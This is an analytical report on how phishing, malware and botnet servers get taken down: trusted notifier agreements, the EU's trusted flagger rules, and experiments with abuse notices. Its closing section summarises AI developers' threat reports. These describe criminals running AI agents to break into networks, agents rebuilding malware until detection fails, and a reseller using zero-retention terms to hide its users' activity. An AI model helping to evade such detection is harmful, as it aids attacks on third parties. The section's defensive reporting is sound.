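The NCSC's own report for 2019 gives reason for caution about the UK's falling share of global phishing. The number of phishing campaigns hosted in the UK had barely changed since 2016, and the share had fallen because phishing grew elsewhere. If a country hosts 50 of the world's 1,000 phishing campaigns and the world total rises to 2,500, its share drops from 5% to 2% even if no sites are removed. The fall of about 30% in UK-hosted phishing links in 2022 is better evidence of a real decline, but it could also reflect criminals' changing preferences.

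A convincing test would need a control group, and the service has none because it tries to remove everything harmful it finds. The *INFERMAL* experiment suggests that some of the sites would have gone offline anyway. Leaving phishing pages unreported would be hard to defend, but the NCSC could randomly assign different kinds of notice to similar sites and compare the results. Netcraft has said that it and the NCSC have an "experimental design" for the new notifications service, so they may be working toward such a comparison.

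Comparing countries is another possibility. The NCSC said in its reports for 2019 and 2021 that it hoped other governments would set up similar services. But such comparisons can easily be inconclusive, as the evaluation of the Dutch AbuseHUB scheme was.

The NCSC's reliance on Netcraft makes independent checking more important. Netcraft looks for the sites, reports them, sorts the public's emails and supplies data on the results. If it systematically missed one type of scam, or counted sites as removed too early, the NCSC might not notice. The NCSC could pay one of the other takedown providers that receive the public's links to recheck a random sample of Netcraft's takedowns each month, which would cost little compared with the service itself.

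## Trusted notifier and trusted flagger agreements

Namecheap voluntarily gave the NCSC faster routes for urgent reports. Trusted notifier agreements turn this kind of voluntary help into a formal promise, while the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires platforms to prioritise reports from trusted flaggers. That duty mainly concerns posts, videos and listings, and it doesn't apply to companies that only rent out servers.

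### Whom a registry or registrar trusts

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Trusted Notifiers* (2022) describes the voluntary form. Its advice is for registries and registrars, which it calls operators, but a hosting company could use most of it. It distinguishes five kinds of reporter or adviser:

| Who | Why the operator listens | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Local police or prosecutors | They could seize the domain anyway | May act without a court order |
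| Reporter with a formal agreement | A contract or memorandum | Whatever the agreement says |
| Habitual notifier | A record of good reports | May give its reports priority |
| Verifier | Expert knowledge | Asks for advice on somebody else's report |
| Court or regulator with binding powers | The law | Must comply |

The network uses the term "trusted notifier" only for the first two. Spamhaus and Netcraft would usually be habitual notifiers, since many providers take their reports seriously without a contract.

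A notifier's trusted status applies only to one operator and one subject. A film industry association that one registry trusts on piracy has no special standing with another registry, or with the same registry on phishing. The operator can withdraw the status at any time.

### Evidence, decisions and the cost of mistakes

Before signing an agreement, a notifier normally has to show that it knows its subject and understands how the operator works. It also has to send reports that the operator can act on, without overwhelming the operator's staff. The operator may ask for up-to-date statistics on the accuracy of the notifier's reports, or require an outside party to review its methods for identifying abuse.

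In return, the operator can promise to look at the notifier's reports first, to respond within a fixed time, or to take a particular action once somebody has confirmed the abuse. The agreement can also specify whether the operator tells the domain's owner before or after acting.

The most important term in these agreements is who decides whether to suspend a domain. In one version, the operator suspends the domain whenever a report contains the required evidence, without checking the claim. The network gives child sexual abuse material as an example, because almost everyone agrees that it should be removed and an operator's staff may break the law by looking at it. In the other version, the operator reviews the notifier's reports sooner but still judges each case under its own terms of service.

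Suppose a registry has agreed to suspend domains without checking a notifier's reports, and the notifier wrongly reports the florist's domain. The florist loses the website and email for two days and threatens to sue the registry. If the agreement includes an indemnity, the notifier pays the registry's legal costs and any damages. A weaker clause might only oblige the notifier to help the registry in court. Without either clause, the registry bears the cost, and the notifier risks little except its trusted status.

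All of these terms are optional, and the florist has no say in them. The florist may not even know the agreement exists, because the network also leaves disclosure to negotiation.

Good terms could prevent mistakes like the one at itch.io, for example by requiring a last look at the reported link before any suspension.

### Four links from the film industry

The film industry's Motion Picture Association (MPA) signed an agreement in 2016 with Donuts, a registry that is now part of Identity Digital. The music industry's association, the RIAA, later signed one too. In the third quarter of 2022, the MPA reported four links to Identity Digital and the RIAA reported none, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA's Pirate Domain Name Policing Efforts Are Unspectacular*. That quarter, Identity Digital opened 3,225 abuse cases of all kinds and closed 4,615 domains, mostly for phishing. The previous report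 listed six links from the MPA and none from the RIAA.

The agreements evidently didn't lead to the mass suspension of pirate sites, and it is unclear why. TorrentFreak easily found infringing links on Identity Digital's domains, but these weren't the most prominent pirate sites, so the two associations may have had better targets elsewhere. Neither association would explain, and the MPA cited a non-disclosure agreement. The published figures didn't show which domains the MPA had reported or what happened to them.

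Identity Digital has since published more detail about abuse in general. It reviewed 85,852 reported domains in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Shah's slide presentation for the company, *Evidence Based DNS abuse mitigation*. The table shows how many of them the registry itself put on hold.

| Type of abuse | Domains reported | Put on hold by the registry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 21,207 | 3,474 | 16% |
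| Malware | 620 | 22 | 4% |
| Botnets | 624 | 40 | 6% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Prescription medicines | 185 | 36 | 19% |
| Other | 63,842 | 566 | 1% |

Despite the low shares, registrars may have taken many of the other domains offline. Identity Digital first checks the evidence and passes well-supported reports to the registrar, and it applies a hold only if the registrar doesn't act in time. Reports on some domains also lacked enough evidence.

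The reports of child sexual abuse material are the closest thing in the table to a test of trusted notifiers. They come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), one of Identity Digital's trusted notifiers, and from other parties. The registry put more than half of these domains on hold, over three times the share for phishing. Trust in the IWF could explain some of this difference, but a registry would treat such material as urgent whoever reported it, and there were only 62 domains. Shah gives no separate figures for the MPA or the RIAA.

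### ICANN's contract duties

Since April 2024, amended contracts with ICANN have required registrars and registries for generic endings such as .com and .org to act against some kinds of abuse, whoever reports it. A registrar with actionable evidence must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must either act itself or send the evidence to the registrar, as Identity Digital does.

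The registrar's duty to act covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. It doesn't cover piracy, hate speech or fake shops that don't steal login details. A reporter with good evidence of a botnet domain therefore needs a trusted notifier agreement less than a film studio reporting piracy does, because the registrar already has to act on that evidence.

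Anyone who thinks a registrar has ignored its duty can complain to ICANN. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often registrars ignore their duty. ICANN (2025) warns that its totals include every complaint in which the sender ticked a box for abuse, not just those with valid, actionable evidence.

ICANN's contracts don't bind hosting companies or the registries of national endings such as .nl. If a criminal uses a .com domain for a botnet controller, the registrar must deal with the domain, but no ICANN contract requires the hosting company to switch off the server. If infected machines reach the controller by IP address instead, ICANN's contracts don't apply.

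### Shared reporting channels

A trusted notifier agreement connects one reporter with one operator. A non-profit that wanted agreements with hundreds of registrars would have to negotiate each separately, so several projects try to share the work.

NetBeacon, a free service from an institute set up by the .org registry, takes reports of abusive domains from anyone, converts them to a standard format and sends them to the right registrar. This addresses some of the problems abuse.ch had in 2018, when its automated reports ran into web forms and dead mailboxes. The registrar still has to decide whether to believe the reporter, but a complete report with the evidence attached is easier to check.

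The Global Signal Exchange, which Google founded with an anti-scam alliance and a research organisation, works at an earlier stage. Its members pool signs of fraud, such as scam links, so each can use them on its own service. This resembles the sharing that Moore and Clayton wanted from takedown firms. But a shared link leads to a takedown only if a member removes the site itself or reports it to a company that can.

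In a trusted notifier network, many operators can rely on the same notifiers instead of vetting each one themselves. eco mentions such networks in its account of an industry discussion. Participants in that discussion also acknowledged that legal advisers sometimes delay cooperation, and they wanted clearer rules on how privacy law, the DSA and the EU's cybersecurity directive limit what companies may share.

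Pooling also spreads mistakes faster. If a notifier wrongly reports the florist to one registrar, that registrar may notice, but if 50 companies receive the same report from a source they have all agreed to trust, the florist may have to correct it with each of them.

### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the DSA uses a public procedure, rather than private agreement, to decide who becomes a trusted flagger. An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator in its own EU country. The article's text, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, requires the applicant to have particular expertise in detecting and reporting illegal content, be independent of any online platform, and submit its reports diligently, accurately and objectively.

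The status then applies to every platform that Article 22 covers, within the flagger's field of expertise. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, only organisations based in the EU can apply. That excludes abuse.ch while it is based only in Switzerland, but Shadowserver could perhaps apply through its European organisation.

Priority means the platform must process the flagger's notices before others and decide on them "without undue delay". The law sets no deadline in hours. It also doesn't oblige the platform to remove the reported content, because the platform still decides whether that content is illegal.

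A trusted flagger must publish a yearly report on its notices. The regulator can suspend or revoke a flagger's status if its notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported, according to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026). In Ireland, the status expires after three years, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM names three more as 'trusted flaggers'* (2026).

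Platforms had similar schemes of their own before the law and still do. A study for the European Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governments four (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). YouTube and Meta each run one open to experts on any of their policies.

### A company that only rents out servers

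The DSA divides companies into layers, each with more duties than the one below it. A hosting service stores information for its customers. An online platform is a hosting service that also distributes that information to the public at the customer's request, as a social network or marketplace does. According to the law's introductory recitals, web hosting and cloud computing services don't normally count as platforms when they only supply the infrastructure for someone else's website.

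Article 22 of the DSA binds only platforms, and the DSA exempts most small ones. A trusted flagger that finds a phishing page on a rented server can report the page to the hosting company, but the company does not have to prioritize the report.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting company to let anyone report illegal content electronically and to decide on each notice in a timely, diligent and objective way. Under Article 6, the company can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. For this purpose, a precise notice from a member of the public has the same legal force as one from a trusted flagger.

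Even these duties may not help much with a botnet controller, because they concern illegal content and a controller might publish nothing. The DSA defines illegal content to include information connected with an illegal activity, so a reporter could argue that the controller's commands qualify. But a hosting company's terms of service are a simpler basis for switching the server off.

### Ninety flaggers, but for what?

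The European Commission's list of trusted flaggers contained 71 organisations on 28 April 2026. Many had more than one field, so the numbers in this table add up to far more than 71.

| Field | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 25 |
| Cyber violence | 25 |
| Illegal speech | 25 |
| Intellectual property | 23 |
| Protection of minors | 23 |
| Data protection and privacy | 14 |
| Violence | 13 |
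| Risk for public security | 11 |
| Illegal products | 9 |
| Malware or botnets | 0 |

Phishing fits under scams and fraud, so the list has some use against internet abuse. Its members in that category include the Irish central bank and the Estonian banking association. But the organisations that find most malicious servers are not on the list. Latvia's CERT.LV is the only national CSIRT on it, and has priority only for cyber violence.

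By 6 November the number of trusted flaggers had grown to 90, in 22 countries, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). Her overview mentions child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups, copyright holders and financial supervisors, but no security companies. Croatia's first trusted flagger is a centre for missing and exploited children. HAKOM's *First Decision Granting Trusted Flagger Status Adopted in Croatia* (2026) lists the centre's fields, which range from online violence to fraud and human trafficking but don't include malware.

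This gap probably reflects the law's purpose more than neglect by regulators. A security firm gains little from priority at a social network if the servers it wants taken down are at hosting companies that don't have to prioritize its notices.

Trusted flaggers also send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026).

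The Commission published draft guidelines for the system in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were still pending on 18 November, and the European Board for Digital Services (2026) doesn't mention them in its summary of the national regulators' meeting the next day.

eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) complains that some national regulators have approved several applicants within months, while others have long backlogs and no published timetable. It suggests that regulators review one another's decisions on unfamiliar applicants such as cybersecurity firms, so that the same firm isn't acceptable in one country and unacceptable in the next.

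eco also opposes the draft's recommendation that platforms let flaggers submit notices through a direct software connection, because the law doesn't require it. The recommendation seems sensible for phishing, though, given Axur's trouble with web forms.

### Are trusted reports faster and more accurate?

Supporters argue that expert notifiers have good reason to be careful because they must prove their accuracy before their reports get priority, and can lose that priority later. A provider that reviews these reports first saves time and removes harmful material sooner.

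The reasoning is plausible, but there is little good evidence for it. NMHH's *The Internet Hotline has been operating as a trusted flagger* (2025) reports that Hungary's Internet Hotline worked more effectively with Meta, Google, TikTok and other platforms in its first year as a trusted flagger. NMHH is the authority that runs the hotline and granted it that status, so this is not an independent assessment.

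The yearly reports should eventually help, since they must include what the platforms did about each flagger's notices. But a high removal rate wouldn't prove that the notices were accurate, because if a platform removes whatever a trusted flagger reports, the rate will be close to 100% even when many of the notices are wrong. To measure accuracy, somebody independent would have to recheck a sample of the removed content.

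### Private censorship and official pressure

Critics say that giving selected organisations privileged access to the people who delete content is a danger to free speech. *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (Kwaśniewski, 2026) calls the guidelines the final part of a system for deciding what Europeans may say online. The Commission responds that flaggers only report content and that platforms decide whether to remove it.

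A platform that keeps a post after a trusted flagger has called it illegal takes on a legal risk, while deleting the post has almost no downside for the platform, so platforms will probably delete some lawful posts. But trusted flaggers submit only 0.1% of notices, so they can hardly be the main cause of such deletions, and a well-argued notice from anyone else creates the same legal risk.

The censorship objection also matters much less for some kinds of abuse than for others. Running a botnet controller does not express an opinion. A notifier who wrongly reports one may cut off an innocent customer, but logs and a malware sample can settle the dispute. By contrast, a court may have to decide whether a post is unlawful hate speech or harsh criticism.

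Another problem is that companies may not feel free to refuse official reporters. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals. According to Jahangir, a coalition of 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders".

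The Commission's own draft gives the coalition a strong argument. Paragraph 31 recommends that authorities with the power to order removals should not also be trusted flaggers, except for departments that are sufficiently independent and lack that power. eco doubts that even this separation would work in practice. The Frontex proposal isn't quite what the draft warns against, since Frontex would request orders rather than issue them, but this difference may not reassure a platform's lawyers.

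### Commercial interests

A private notifier may be tempted to report whatever suits its clients. Under the draft guidelines, regulators should give extra scrutiny to applicants without a public-interest mission. eco replies that firms that report phishing for clients have a strong incentive to be accurate, because false alarms would annoy their clients, damage their reputation with platforms and put their trusted flagger status at risk.

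That is probably true of a fake bank login page, where the client wants only the fraud removed. It is less convincing when the client also wants something lawful removed, as Funko's dispute with itch.io showed. Ten of the 25 organisations with priority for scams in April also had it for intellectual property. Some of the ten are non-profits with no brand to defend, but having both kinds of priority makes it easier to present a copyright complaint as fraud.

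eco itself suggests a useful safeguard. Regulators could check whether an applicant's reports are proportionate, and whether it writes to the company best able to fix the problem or just to the most convenient one. A firm that regularly asked registrars to suspend whole domains because of one bad page would fail such a test.

### Who can appeal

People who lose a website to a mistaken report need a quick way to get it back, but voluntary agreements don't guarantee one. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network asks notifiers to accept the outcome of whatever appeal procedure the operator has, but it doesn't require the operator to have one. At Identity Digital, a registrar can appeal against a hold by sending further information, so the domain's owner would have to persuade the registrar to appeal.

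Under the DSA, someone whose post is removed from an online platform can complain to the platform free of charge and then take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. These rights, like the priority given to trusted flaggers' notices, apply only to online platforms. A customer whose rented server is taken offline over allegedly illegal content is normally entitled to a statement of reasons, but may then have to rely on the hosting company's goodwill or go to court.

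## How much takedown activity depends on these intermediaries

European law gives trusted flaggers no priority at a company that only rents out servers, so the company largely decides whose reports to act on. The most detailed evidence of how one company decided comes from *Tickets to Hide*, in which Bijmans and colleagues analysed nine years of the company's records, copied by Dutch investigators during a raid in September 2020. The company had long had a reputation for hosting abuse.

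### Nine years of reports to one host

Between August 2011 and the raid, the company received 1,309,540 abuse reports from 9,594 senders. It sent 9,227 client notifications. The researchers could link 34,240 of the reports, or 2.6%, to one of these notifications. More than three quarters of all the reports concerned copyright or trademarks, and the company ignored nearly all of those. Without them, the rate is higher:

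(34,240 − 4,200) / (1,309,540 − 1,000,730) = 30,040 / 308,810 = 9.7%

The notification rate (the share of reports linked to a client notification) was far higher for some reporters than for others. The table compares their rates with the rate for the whole category, which usually covers more than the one kind of abuse listed.

| Reporter | Subject | Reporter's rate | Category's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
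| Spamhaus | Botnet controllers | 84% | 11.1% |
| Spamhaus | Vulnerability scanning, comment spam | 83% | 3.9% |
| Netcraft | Phishing | 72% | 8.6% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% | 19.0% |
| PhishLabs | Phishing | 54% | 8.6% |
| Dutch hotline | Child sexual abuse material | 24% | 45.6% |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Child sexual abuse material | 16% | 45.6% |
| NetResult, a takedown firm | Copyright | 0.3% | 0.4% |
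| A honeypot operator | Comment spam | 0% | 3.9% |

Automated reports from individual networks mostly went unanswered. At least 57,562 of them came from Fail2Ban, a program that blocks an address after repeated failed logins and can report it to the network's owner, and these rarely led to a client notification.

The rates count reports rather than incidents, which may make automated reporters look less effective than they are. One system sent the same report every 15 seconds. The researchers generally linked a notification to reports from the two weeks before it, so if the company warned a customer at noon, every copy that arrived that afternoon counted as ignored unless another warning followed. The matching can also inflate the rates, because an ignored Fail2Ban report counts as acted on if Spamhaus lists the same address a week later.

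Missing emails are a bigger problem for the 45.6% figure. The company's sent mail contained more than 38,000 automatic replies telling CyberTip, a Canadian service that reports child sexual abuse material, to use an online form instead. The study counts only 9,247 reports of such material in total. If each reply answered a separate report, most of CyberTip's reports are missing from the data, and the true figure would be around 10%.

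These percentages are not takedown rates, because customers could ignore notifications and the company was reluctant to lose customers. It threatened to drop a reseller whose servers were all scanning and guessing passwords, but kept doing business with it. The researchers found only four clients that the company terminated for abuse, all because of denial-of-service attacks. The company was stricter about botnet controllers listed by Spamhaus, automatically suspending customers who didn't respond within six hours.

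Bijmans and colleagues are "very reluctant to generalize" from one disreputable company whose records end in 2020. An honest host would presumably act on more reports and might be less selective about who sent them.

### Reputation, evidence or the power to punish

Fear explains much of Spamhaus's high rates. In December 2011, after Spamhaus escalated from single addresses to the company's entire network, the company complained to the customer responsible that "thousands of people can't email because of you". The company also sent clients 93 notifications because of reports from Level 3, a carrier that could have stopped exchanging traffic with it. It responded to copyright complaints when they came from lawyers or BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation, telling customers that "we cannot afford problems with these people".

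Netcraft could make no comparable threat. It checked its phishing reports thoroughly, supplied detailed evidence and kept watching the pages, so the company could act quickly and had little hope that Netcraft would drop the matter. But the company didn't take all of Netcraft's reports seriously. One of its mailboxes had a folder called "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop", which contained 2,653 emails.

Emailed reports from child protection hotlines had surprisingly little success, given how seriously most people take the subject. The company later launched an online form for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports submitted through it led to a client notification. The form made reports easier to process, but the Dutch government was also putting heavy pressure on bad hosts at the time, so the high rate can't be credited to the form alone.

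The comparison between Spamhaus and everyone else has the same problem. Spamhaus may have reported clearer cases with better evidence, as well as having more power. Separating these explanations would require sending the same evidence under different names.

### Experiments with notices

Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, ran an experiment on 486 websites that the Asprox botnet had hacked. They randomly chose which sites to report and from which sender. The hosts and owners of 80 sites got reports from an unknown researcher with a Gmail address, those of 78 from Delft University of Technology, and those of 82 from StopBadware, an anti-malware non-profit. The other 246 sites, the control group, got no notice. Apart from the sender, the messages differed only in their link to cleanup advice, which went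 to a website that matched the sender.

The attackers changed their methods partway through, so the team analysed the two periods separately. The table shows how many sites were clean after 16 days.

| Sender | December 2014 | January–February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% of 17 | 26% of 229 |
| Individual | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 48% of 62 |

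The notices clearly helped, but the sender's reputation made no significant difference. The December groups were so small that StopBadware's lead could easily be chance, and in the larger second round, notices from an unknown sender using a Gmail account did just as well. That round still had only about 60 sites per group, so a real difference of up to about 18 percentage points in either direction would fit the data. A very large effect of reputation is unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

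This doesn't contradict the Dutch records, because StopBadware couldn't block anyone's mail. A host may not care much who sends a report if the sender can't harm it. If so, a non-profit's reputation alone may not be enough to get results.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter more. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) found that 32% of the malware sites they reported in detail were clean within a day, compared with 13% of unreported sites. Minimal reports did no better than none, and a second notice from another source had no further effect.

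*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) found a similar pattern for pirated videos on Telegram, a messaging platform rather than a hosting company. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for publishers who valued detailed reports, and 12.7% for those who preferred bare links. The evidence is weak because only three of the 14 publishers' teams that replied preferred bare links, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

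A much larger trial, described in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues, 2024), tested notices from researchers with no special standing. In December 2022, the team reported PDF files that attackers had uploaded to other people's websites. The files rank high in search results and lead readers to phishing pages and malware. The team wrote to the contacts for 8,843 affected domains up to three times in a month, and kept another 8,842 as a control group that it notified only at the end. By then, 29.6% of the PDFs in the notified group were gone, compared with 6.1% in the control group.

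The success was mostly temporary. The team found PDFs it hadn't seen before on 97% of the notified websites, which suggests that most hosts never fixed the vulnerability that let attackers upload the files. About 7% of the recipients removed only the examples listed in the email and ignored the attachment with the full list. One host refused to remove anything and insisted that the files weren't phishing.

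These trials also give a rough idea of how many removals the notices caused. Vasek and Moore's 16-day cleanup rates were 62% with a detailed notice and 45% without one, so the notices account for (62 − 45) / 62, or about 27%, of the cleanups among reported sites. The table shows the same calculation for the other trials, combining the three senders in the second period of the Asprox experiment.

| Trial | Removed with notice | Removed without | Share of removals due to notices |
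|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sites, 2011 | 62% | 45% | 27% |
| Asprox sites, early 2015 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| Clickbait PDFs, 2022 | 29.6% | 6.1% | 80% |

In the *INFERMAL* trial, reporting phishing domains to registrars appeared to have about zero effect on takedowns, because reported domains lasted slightly longer than unreported ones. Notices seem to matter most for abuse that nobody else is pursuing, such as clickbait PDFs. These stayed online for about five months on average, and Google's blocklist contained only 0.4% of the links.

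Reporters can't measure the effect of their reports without a control group. StopBadware once claimed that 67% of the links it reported were taken down or cleaned up, according to Help Net Security's *Best practices for reporting malware*. If nearly half of such sites are cleaned up without being reported, as in Vasek and Moore's control group, the reports may have caused only a minority of those outcomes.

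### What hosts find for themselves

Outside reporters matter more when hosts find less of the abuse themselves. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies, conducted between August 2024 and June 2025. Most companies that owned their hardware monitored traffic, memory and other resources, but mainly to keep the service running. One owner said that "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". A phishing page on a customer's website uses almost none of these resources, so this monitoring won't reveal it.

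A few companies scanned customers' files for known malware, and two checked how secure their customers' sites were. The rest mostly discovered abuse by accident or because somebody told them. Small companies that rented their infrastructure often had even less information of their own, and one received abuse reports only through its supplier.

Almost all the companies said they would remove active phishing or malware once they had evidence of it. Four participants named established firms such as Netcraft, whose reports companies generally handled promptly. But hosts also considered well-supported reports from strangers, which fits the results of the Asprox experiment. People may describe their company's habits more favourably than its records would justify.

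The Dutch company's own monitoring did detect one kind of abuse, denial-of-service attacks sent by customers, because the traffic slowed the network for everyone else. The company then warned the customer and sometimes limited the server's connection speed.

The company's records also give a rough upper limit on how many client notifications came from its own monitoring. Bijmans and colleagues found no matching report for 3,120 of the 9,227 notifications. They think that many of the original emails had been deleted or that the complaint had come by telephone, but the company's monitoring must have prompted some of these notifications. Even if it prompted all of them, outside reports came before the other 6,107, or about two thirds. This assumes that the matching was right, and a report about the same address in the previous two weeks may not have prompted the notification.

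Neither study includes much about the largest cloud providers, which can afford to build better detection. Amazon removed near-identical investment scams in half an hour, which suggests that it recognises some abuse automatically. But there seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of the big hosts' takedowns in 2025 or 2026 that began with their own detection.

### Why nobody can give one overall share

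Even a host that kept perfect records could give several honest answers. Suppose it removes 100 malicious servers in a month:

| What prompted the removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| An abuse report | 40 |
| The host's scanner, using an outside abuse feed | 30 |
| The host's own traffic monitoring | 20 |
| A stolen payment card | 10 |

The host could say that outsiders reported 40% of the servers and that it found the other 60% itself. But 70% of the removals depended on outside information, because the host's scanner would have missed another 30 servers without the feed. And if 15 of the 40 reported servers would have gone offline anyway, only 25% of the servers went offline because of abuse reports. A transparency report that gave only the share of abuse found "proactively" wouldn't distinguish between these measures.

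The experiments measure the effect of one additional report, so they don't solve this problem. Suppose Spamhaus, Netcraft and a bank all report the same phishing page. The host would still have removed the page if any one of them hadn't reported it, but the page might have stayed up for weeks if none of them had. Testing each reporter separately would therefore suggest that none of them matters. *INFERMAL* may have found an effect near zero because registrars already had plenty of outside reports, not because they could do without them.

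Another approach is to ask hosts what prompted their takedowns. Hosts credited 583 takedowns at least partly to *ReDence*'s reports, equal to about three fifths of the increase in offline sites over the following week. But only 26 of the 71 hosting providers gave such a confirmation; 18 only acknowledged receipt and 27 never replied. The providers that answered may also be the ones most likely to act on reports.

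Comparing hosts that receive abuse data with hosts that don't has a similar weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied malware links that StopBadware shared with hosts that had requested them. Hosts that request this data probably care more about abuse than hosts that don't.

The total number of takedowns across the internet is also unknown. The British government counts links and campaigns, registries count domains, and Spamhaus counts controllers. Nobody can add these counts together, because one phishing campaign may involve a dozen links, three domains and two servers. Criminals also abandon some sites, and an outside observer can't tell these from sites that a host removed.

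At small and medium-sized hosts, most takedowns of phishing pages, malware and botnet controllers probably begin with outside information, because these hosts mostly monitor their servers for other reasons. Hosts are probably much more likely to notice denial-of-service attacks themselves. At the largest cloud providers, outside information could prompt anything from a small minority to a large majority of takedowns.

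### If one intermediary failed

Losing one reporter matters less when another would have reported the same server. Vasek and Moore's finding about second notices suggests that some reports are redundant. But most of the addresses in the 47 feeds that Li and colleagues compared appeared in only one feed, so losing one would leave gaps the others don't fill. Phishing blocklists have a similar problem, and Lim and colleagues called for better synchronisation between these lists because some domains took more than a year to be listed.

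Spamhaus would probably be the hardest to replace. If it stopped operating, mail providers would notice first, because its blocklists would soon miss new spammers. The effect on takedowns would come later, as reluctant hosts realised that they could ignore complaints without having their customers' mail blocked. A competitor could collect much of the same data, but hosts would have no reason to fear its list until many mail providers used it.

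If Shadowserver failed, network owners and national CSIRTs would stop receiving its daily reports the next day. Commercial scanning companies could sell similar data on vulnerable servers, but many CSIRTs can't pay for it. Takedowns might not change much at first, since so many of the reports concern machines that need repair. The sinkholes would be a more urgent problem, as they were in the 2020 funding crisis, because criminals could regain control of infected machines if no one took over the domains. A successor would need the cooperation of courts and registries as well as new servers.

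If Netcraft stopped doing takedowns, its clients could hire a competitor, but the British government's takedown service would have no contractor until the NCSC appointed another. Any new firm would also have to set up its own direct connections to hosts and registrars, the route Netcraft uses for most of its takedowns. In the meantime, more reports would have to go through the ordinary abuse queue.

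Google is a less obvious dependency because it mostly protects users by warning them. More than 84% of users have browsers that include its Safe Browsing list, according to Stivala and colleagues' study of clickbait PDFs. Google also contacts website owners directly. *Remedying Web Hijacking* followed 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015, and found that direct contact made cleanup over 50% more likely and shortened infections by at least 62%. The owners Google could reach may have been more attentive than the rest, so the contact may not explain all of the improvement. If Google stopped, other browser companies could still show their own warnings, but few organisations could find and contact so many owners.

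Some of these intermediaries also depend on one another. URLhaus looks up hosts' contact addresses in Abusix's database before it sends its reports. If that database disappeared, abuse.ch could use public registration records instead, though more of its emails would probably bounce. Losing Spamhaus would be much more serious for abuse.ch, because Spamhaus Technology is the main licensee of its data and helps to pay for its platforms. A financial failure at Spamhaus could therefore cut off reports from both Spamhaus and abuse.ch, which a host might think are independent sources.

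## What AI developers share about misuse of their models

Unlike the reporters described so far, a company that sells access to its own AI model can see some abuse directly, because every request to the model passes through its machines. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publish accounts of customers they have banned. These accounts cover misuse by customers, not break-ins by the developers' own agents, and have so far given hosting companies little to act on.

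### What a developer can see

A criminal might rent a server and run an AI agent on it that uses stolen passwords to break into companies' networks. The agent is a program that repeatedly requests its next step from a commercial model. The model returns a command, known as a tool call, such as an instruction to scan a certain address. The program runs the command and includes the result in its next request.

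The hosting company has its customer records and can see how much traffic goes to each destination. It can't read the requests to the model, because they are encrypted. The AI developer can normally read the criminal's instructions, every command and every result. But it can only ban the account, which leaves the server running.

| What the developer sees | What it could share | Use to a hosting company |
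|---|---|---|
| IP address that sends the requests | The address and exact times | Identifies the customer, unless the address belongs to a proxy |
| Commands and their results | Addresses and domains of controllers or of servers holding stolen data | Shows what a customer's server is for |
| Malicious code the model wrote | File hashes, or patterns for recognising the code | Little, if the criminal keeps changing the code |
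| Account and payment details | Names, email addresses, card details | May link several accounts, but may be stolen |
| Pattern of requests | A description of the method | Little, since the host can't read the requests |

File hashes can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. If the products did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

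Account details can point to the wrong person. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The activist's requests were mixed with the key owners' requests, so a developer that reported the account holders would have accused the victims of the theft. Another account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

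Sometimes the developer can't read the requests afterwards, because some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which nobody stores the content. Anthropic found a reseller using such an arrangement to hide what its users were doing.

### Threat reports in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI issued at least six threat reports between February 2024 and June 2025, judging by a list in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) that it publishes these reports to support the US and allied governments, industry partners and others.

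Most of the cases concern written content rather than server activity. The ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, included a job scam from Cambodia and comment spam from the Philippines. In October, OpenAI reported banning a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". Social networks can probably do more with such findings than hosting companies can.

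OpenAI also found that criminals often use several companies' models, so each developer sees only part of an operation. Private tips can help. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned group that had returned to its platform, Anthropic found and removed an account that was producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya in batches of 50.

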